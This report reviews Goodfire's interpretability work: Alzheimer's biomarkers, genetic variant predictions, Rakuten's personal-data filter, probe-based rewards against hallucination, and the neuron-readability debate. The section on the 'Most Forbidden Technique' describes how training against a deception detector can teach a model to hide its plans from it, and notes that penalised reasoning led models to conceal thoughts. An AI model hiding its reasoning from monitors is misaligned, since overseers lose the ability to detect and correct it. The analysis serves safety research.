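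Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team worked backwards from the prediction. The team first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer and found that the activations encoded each fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its location in the genome less well. Because probes can show that information is present but not whether the classifier uses it, the team then trained an SAE on the same layer and calculated how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

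The team had expected methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Fragment length is an established signal in cancer research, and it also has a plausible biological meaning. Cells wrap their DNA around protein spools, with 147 letters on each spool, or 167 including the linking piece. Unusually short fragments can indicate that this packaging has broken down.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It repeatedly resampled the training group and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. It then used these in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict who had Alzheimer's in a separate group of 25 people. The team repeated the procedure for methylation and for the fragments' cell type of origin.

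The results are in AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it may be detecting something specific to Alzheimer's rather than brain disease in general.

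With only 25 people in the test, the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap over much of their range, so the study cannot firmly establish that one is better. On its website, Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others adapt to particular tasks), whereas the study describes an early proof of concept. Fragment length could reflect the disease or how the samples were collected. Finding out will take laboratory experiments and larger, more varied groups of patients. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way.

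Researchers might also have found this without examining Pleiades's internals. The final test uses ordinary measurements and statistics, and someone who knew the cancer literature could have thought to try fragment length. But apparently nobody had tried it systematically for Alzheimer's, and there are many other candidates to test. Goodfire calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model's internals helped the team decide what to test first. That help is modest, but it would be valuable if hypotheses chosen this way turned out to be right more often than an expert's guesses, which one promising case can't establish.

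### Genetic variants and materials

In April 2026 Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database of differences in human DNA and their effects on health. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* reports that a probe on Evo 2's activations separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants, outperforming existing tools. Further probes estimate which biological functions a variant disrupts, and a language model uses their readings to write an explanation. Another language model rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the readings. The AUROC score is very high, but it can't be checked on the roughly 2 million variants whose effects are unknown, which are the ones doctors most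 need help with. Goodfire calls the predictions hypotheses that still need experimental validation, and the paper was under peer review when it announced them. In materials science, Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI in July 2025 and published a "self-correcting search" method in April 2026 to speed up the discovery of new materials.

### Finding personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted a filter to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before other systems processed them. The filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message, work in both English and Japanese, and miss very little personal data. Rakuten also didn't want to train it on real customers' personal data, so Goodfire had to use messages written by a language model and hope that the filter would also work on real ones.

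Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the design, in which a copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model but never generates a reply. An SAE converts the copy's layer 12 activations into 32,768 features, and a small classifier uses these to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of them. The activations help because they depend on context. For example, the word "Jordan" should produce different activations after "my name is" than after "a flight to".

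Goodfire tested the probes on synthetic messages, on synthetic messages altered to look more like Rakuten's, and on real ones. SAE probes held up better on the real messages than probes that read the raw activations directly. They scored 96% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. When Goodfire instead prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data and write out its answer, the score was 51%. Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times. (Goodfire's customer page puts the range at 15 to 500.)

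The gap between 51% and 96% exaggerates the benefit of looking inside the model, because the probe had learned from labelled examples of personal data while the prompted model worked from instructions. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same synthetic messages. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat it when finding at least half of the piece was enough.

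The cost savings do not depend on the SAE, since a probe on raw activations is just as cheap. The SAE did improve performance on real and Japanese data, which surprised Goodfire because most earlier studies had found that SAE features gave probes no advantage. On English text alone, the SAE probes did not beat the ordinary ones. Goodfire suggests that the SAE may have helped because of the unusually large shift from synthetic to real data and the amount of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The notes to Latent Space's interview with Deng and Bissell, from a few months later, list detecting personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. These comparisons may also reveal little about SAEs in general. The researcher Sam Marks has argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce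 probes that generalise much better.

Rakuten put the SAE probes into production, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of SAEs by a company to guard a language model. This is the clearest commercial success of the three projects because a large company now relies on the method daily. However, Rakuten and Goodfire staff wrote the published evaluation together, so it is not independent.

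Goodfire says that in some contexts "you shouldn't!" use a probe instead of a fine-tuned model. Its case for probes is that they are easy to add. Once Llama is processing every message, a second probe, such as one for medical information, takes almost no extra computing power and can't make the first one worse. Extending a fine-tuned model means retraining it and checking that it still does its old job, or running another model beside it. Probes could therefore save a good deal of money for a company with dozens of rules to enforce. But Goodfire's own results favour the fine-tuned model for a company that only wants to catch personal data, because that model is smaller and at least as accurate.

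## Two disputed claims: training on internal signals and reading single neurons

Rakuten's probes filter messages without changing the model. In February 2026 Goodfire went further and used probes to decide what a model learns, which people in AI safety have repeatedly warned against. Later that year its researchers argued that a model's individual neurons are far easier to read than the field had believed. If they are right, the main reason for training SAEs, on which Goodfire built Ember, is weaker than it seemed.

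### Turning a probe into a reward

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer quickly. Checking a claim about a historical figure takes a person or a language model with web search, and both are too slow and expensive for the number of answers training requires. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to do the checking, with the aim of reducing hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

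The researchers had Gemma write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. With the probes in place, training worked as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer.
2. Another estimates the probability that each claim is hallucinated.
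3. If the probability is high, the model looks at the claim again in a separate context. It decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. A further probe estimates the probability that the response resolves the problem. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections.

The reward is

$$R = p \times l \times s$$

where $p$ is the probability from step 4, and $l$ and $s$ are scores for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma assigns by reading the response. Multiplying them means that an unreadable or irrelevant response earns little even if $p$ is high. Training therefore rewards the model for repairing false claims, not directly for avoiding them.

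Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* post suggests some reasons why Gemma makes errors that its activations already contain information about. Language models also write fiction, so the model may not be confident that the task calls for accuracy. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers, or the model's fact-checking may be poorly connected to the parts that write the text.

### What the 58% includes

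Hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 questions held out from training, with the probes still running and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair. About 35 percentage points of that drop came from inserting the repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the repairs themselves. Without the probes, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original.

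The original Gemma, with the same probes and repairs placed in its answers, showed a reduction in hallucinations of roughly 31%, so about half of the headline improvement needed no reinforcement learning. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to repair 42% of the ones they caught.

Prasad and colleagues checked for side effects on ten standard benchmarks. The trained model scored within about a point of the original on nine and lost two points on MMLU, a general exam covering many subjects. It made about as many claims per answer as before, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. But the competition mathematics benchmark might not have shown a loss of ability, because the original Gemma scored only 23% on it in Goodfire's setup, compared with a published 84%.

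The probes cost about a ninetieth as much per intervention as Gemini with web search, the judge that had supplied their training labels. For the first 300 training steps, the researchers estimated $3,800 for the probes and $344,000 for Gemini. A much cheaper alternative is to ask Gemma to grade its own repairs from 1 to 10, but the probes beat Gemma's grades by nearly 15 percentage points when each method had to choose the best of 256 attempts. This is good evidence that the activations contained information that a simple prompt did not bring out. However, as in the Rakuten comparison, only the probes had learned from labelled examples. A small judge fine-tuned on Gemini's labels would be a fairer comparison.

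### Intentional design and the "Most Forbidden Technique"

Goodfire presents this work as the first demonstration of intentional design, an approach McGrath had set out in an essay. Developers now mostly train a model, test it, and adjust the data or rewards if they dislike the result. McGrath wants developers to be able to see what a model is learning and correct it during training. Goodfire eventually aims to turn instructions in ordinary language into targeted changes to a model's connections.

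McGrath's main rule is "not fighting gradient descent", the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to improve its score. In the hallucination work, the probes only supply a score, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network. McGrath also wants to use interpretability as a "test set" to check what training has done, which requires the tools to keep working after training.

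Critics doubt that they will. The post *goodfire and training on interpretability* says intentional design seems to be a case of the "Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool that is supposed to catch its bad behaviour. Suppose a detector finds signs that a model is planning to deceive its users, and developers penalise the model whenever it fires. Training can eliminate the penalty either by removing the deception or by making the model represent the same plans in a form the detector does not recognise, and it may produce whichever change is easier. If the detector stopped firing, the developers could not tell from that alone whether the model was honest.

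Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that OpenAI found this with written reasoning, where penalising a model's bad thoughts taught it to hide them. The same result with activations would be worse, because researchers increasingly need activations as a backup to written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

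The objection applies less directly to the hallucination work because, during training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. The reward never uses the trained model's own activations, so the model gains nothing by disguising them. This rules out the most direct way of learning to evade the probes. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, such as a false correction that sounds accurate, but any imperfect judge can be misled this way.

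The frozen copy makes the experiment safer but also less relevant to the rest of intentional design. In effect, Goodfire built a judge that reads text and takes little compute to run, and used interpretability to improve its judgements. A method that acted on the activations or updates of the model being trained would need separate evidence of safety. *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes one such method, which splits each training update into meaningful components and applies only some of them, but its author is unsure whether this avoids the problem.

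Goodfire also has some direct evidence that its probes still worked after training. When the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations, the probes chose successful repairs about as often as they did on the frozen copy's. But this evidence comes from one training run of about 360 steps, on a behaviour that Gemma had no obvious reason to conceal. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change the result.

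A small student project shows that an accurate probe can still make a bad reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed, and the same happened with a larger model. Their subtitle attributes the probe's safety to the design of the reinforcement learning, which fits Goodfire's emphasis on its setup.

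Balsam defended the wider programme on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026 and denied rumours that Goodfire had a hidden research agenda. He is fairly optimistic about monitoring but thinks developers will eventually have to control what models learn. He also thinks they should avoid some training techniques because they are too likely to cause problems. Balsam and the critics therefore agree that some ways of training on internal signals are too dangerous, but they disagree about whether any are safe, and a single experiment on hallucinations cannot settle that.

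### Changing the data instead

Goodfire has another way to influence training that largely avoids the objection. Its predictive data debugging method, published in June 2026, estimates before a full training run which behaviours a dataset will strengthen. Developers can then change the examples without putting a detector in the reward.

Goodfire tested the method on Olmo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes the model's training data, recipes and intermediate versions, so Goodfire could change one part of the training process and measure the effect. Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Ai2 described the work that September.

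This training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to training pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the other discouraged it. The team then tested targeted changes to the data to try to reduce harmful compliance without losing the general improvements.

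Ordinary testing had already revealed the harmful compliance, but the method also found that training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The fault is harmless, but nobody would have thought to test for it, and finding it is closer to what Ho promised customers than his own example of the model fine-tuned on insecure code. The method also points developers to suspicious training examples, which they can read and judge without trusting a probe. It needs the training data, so a company can use it to debug its own model, but most outside auditors can't use it.

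### The neuron for cats and cars

SAEs became popular because individual neurons looked unreadable. Researchers had already found many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things when, in 2023, Anthropic's researchers gave superposition as the reason for learning a dictionary of features instead, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The most famous of these neurons, in an early image-recognition model called Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

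Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition at OpenAI. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread it. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report, he thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. On this view, the neuron detects a single feature, and researchers had mislabelled it.

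Cammarata also revisited an example he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

The essay's most persuasive evidence comes from retraining Inception. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. If networks mixed unrelated concepts when they ran out of room, those versions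 should have had the most confusing neurons.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them its two poles. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks most apparent mixtures of functions arise when training extends a neuron's existing function. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

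Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This is a serious difficulty because a determined researcher who knows what a neuron responds to can find a connection between many pairs of things. A description is more convincing if it can predict what the neuron will do on new text.

### Testing the neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported tests of this kind in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides most of the neurons in each layer among small "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 most active and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly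 on a few strongly active neurons, which are also the ones researchers can describe most precisely.

The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage and was right 95% of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than similar text. In a harder test, the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have several unrelated roles.

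Outside tests have given mixed support. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the 92.2% excludes an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although a better selection method needs only 12% for the same loss. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000, which is a lot to read to explain one word, even if each neuron is readable.

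Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give Cammarata more support. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a Gospel author. It adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were still spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

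Ember's SAEs read the residual stream, to which these neurons add their outputs, and not the neurons themselves, so none of this makes SAEs redundant. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons while Ember's SAEs still addressed a real problem. Researchers could then either untangle the stream or study the neurons that write to it, and studying the neurons would not require training another network first.

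### Readable parts and an understood model

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays three objections from MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

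Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The November paper, which he co-wrote, partly answers Potts because it replaced a hunch about language models with measurements. It does less to answer Hilton, because most neurons could have one describable function while researchers still understood very little of how hundreds of thousands of them produce a particular answer.

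testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the neuron work but compared it with the field's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not hold in the unusual situations where a model does something dangerous. A useful test would be whether neuron descriptions could predict a failure before other methods found it.

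Nanda's team had already moved away from the ambition that Cammarata wants to revive. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues explained that they had turned from reverse-engineering networks to problems they could help solve directly. A year later, two months after Cammarata's essay, Lindsey announced that Anthropic had similarly turned away from full explanation. Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This shift had taken place over the preceding year, so it was not simply a response to Cammarata, but his more hopeful evidence did not reverse it.
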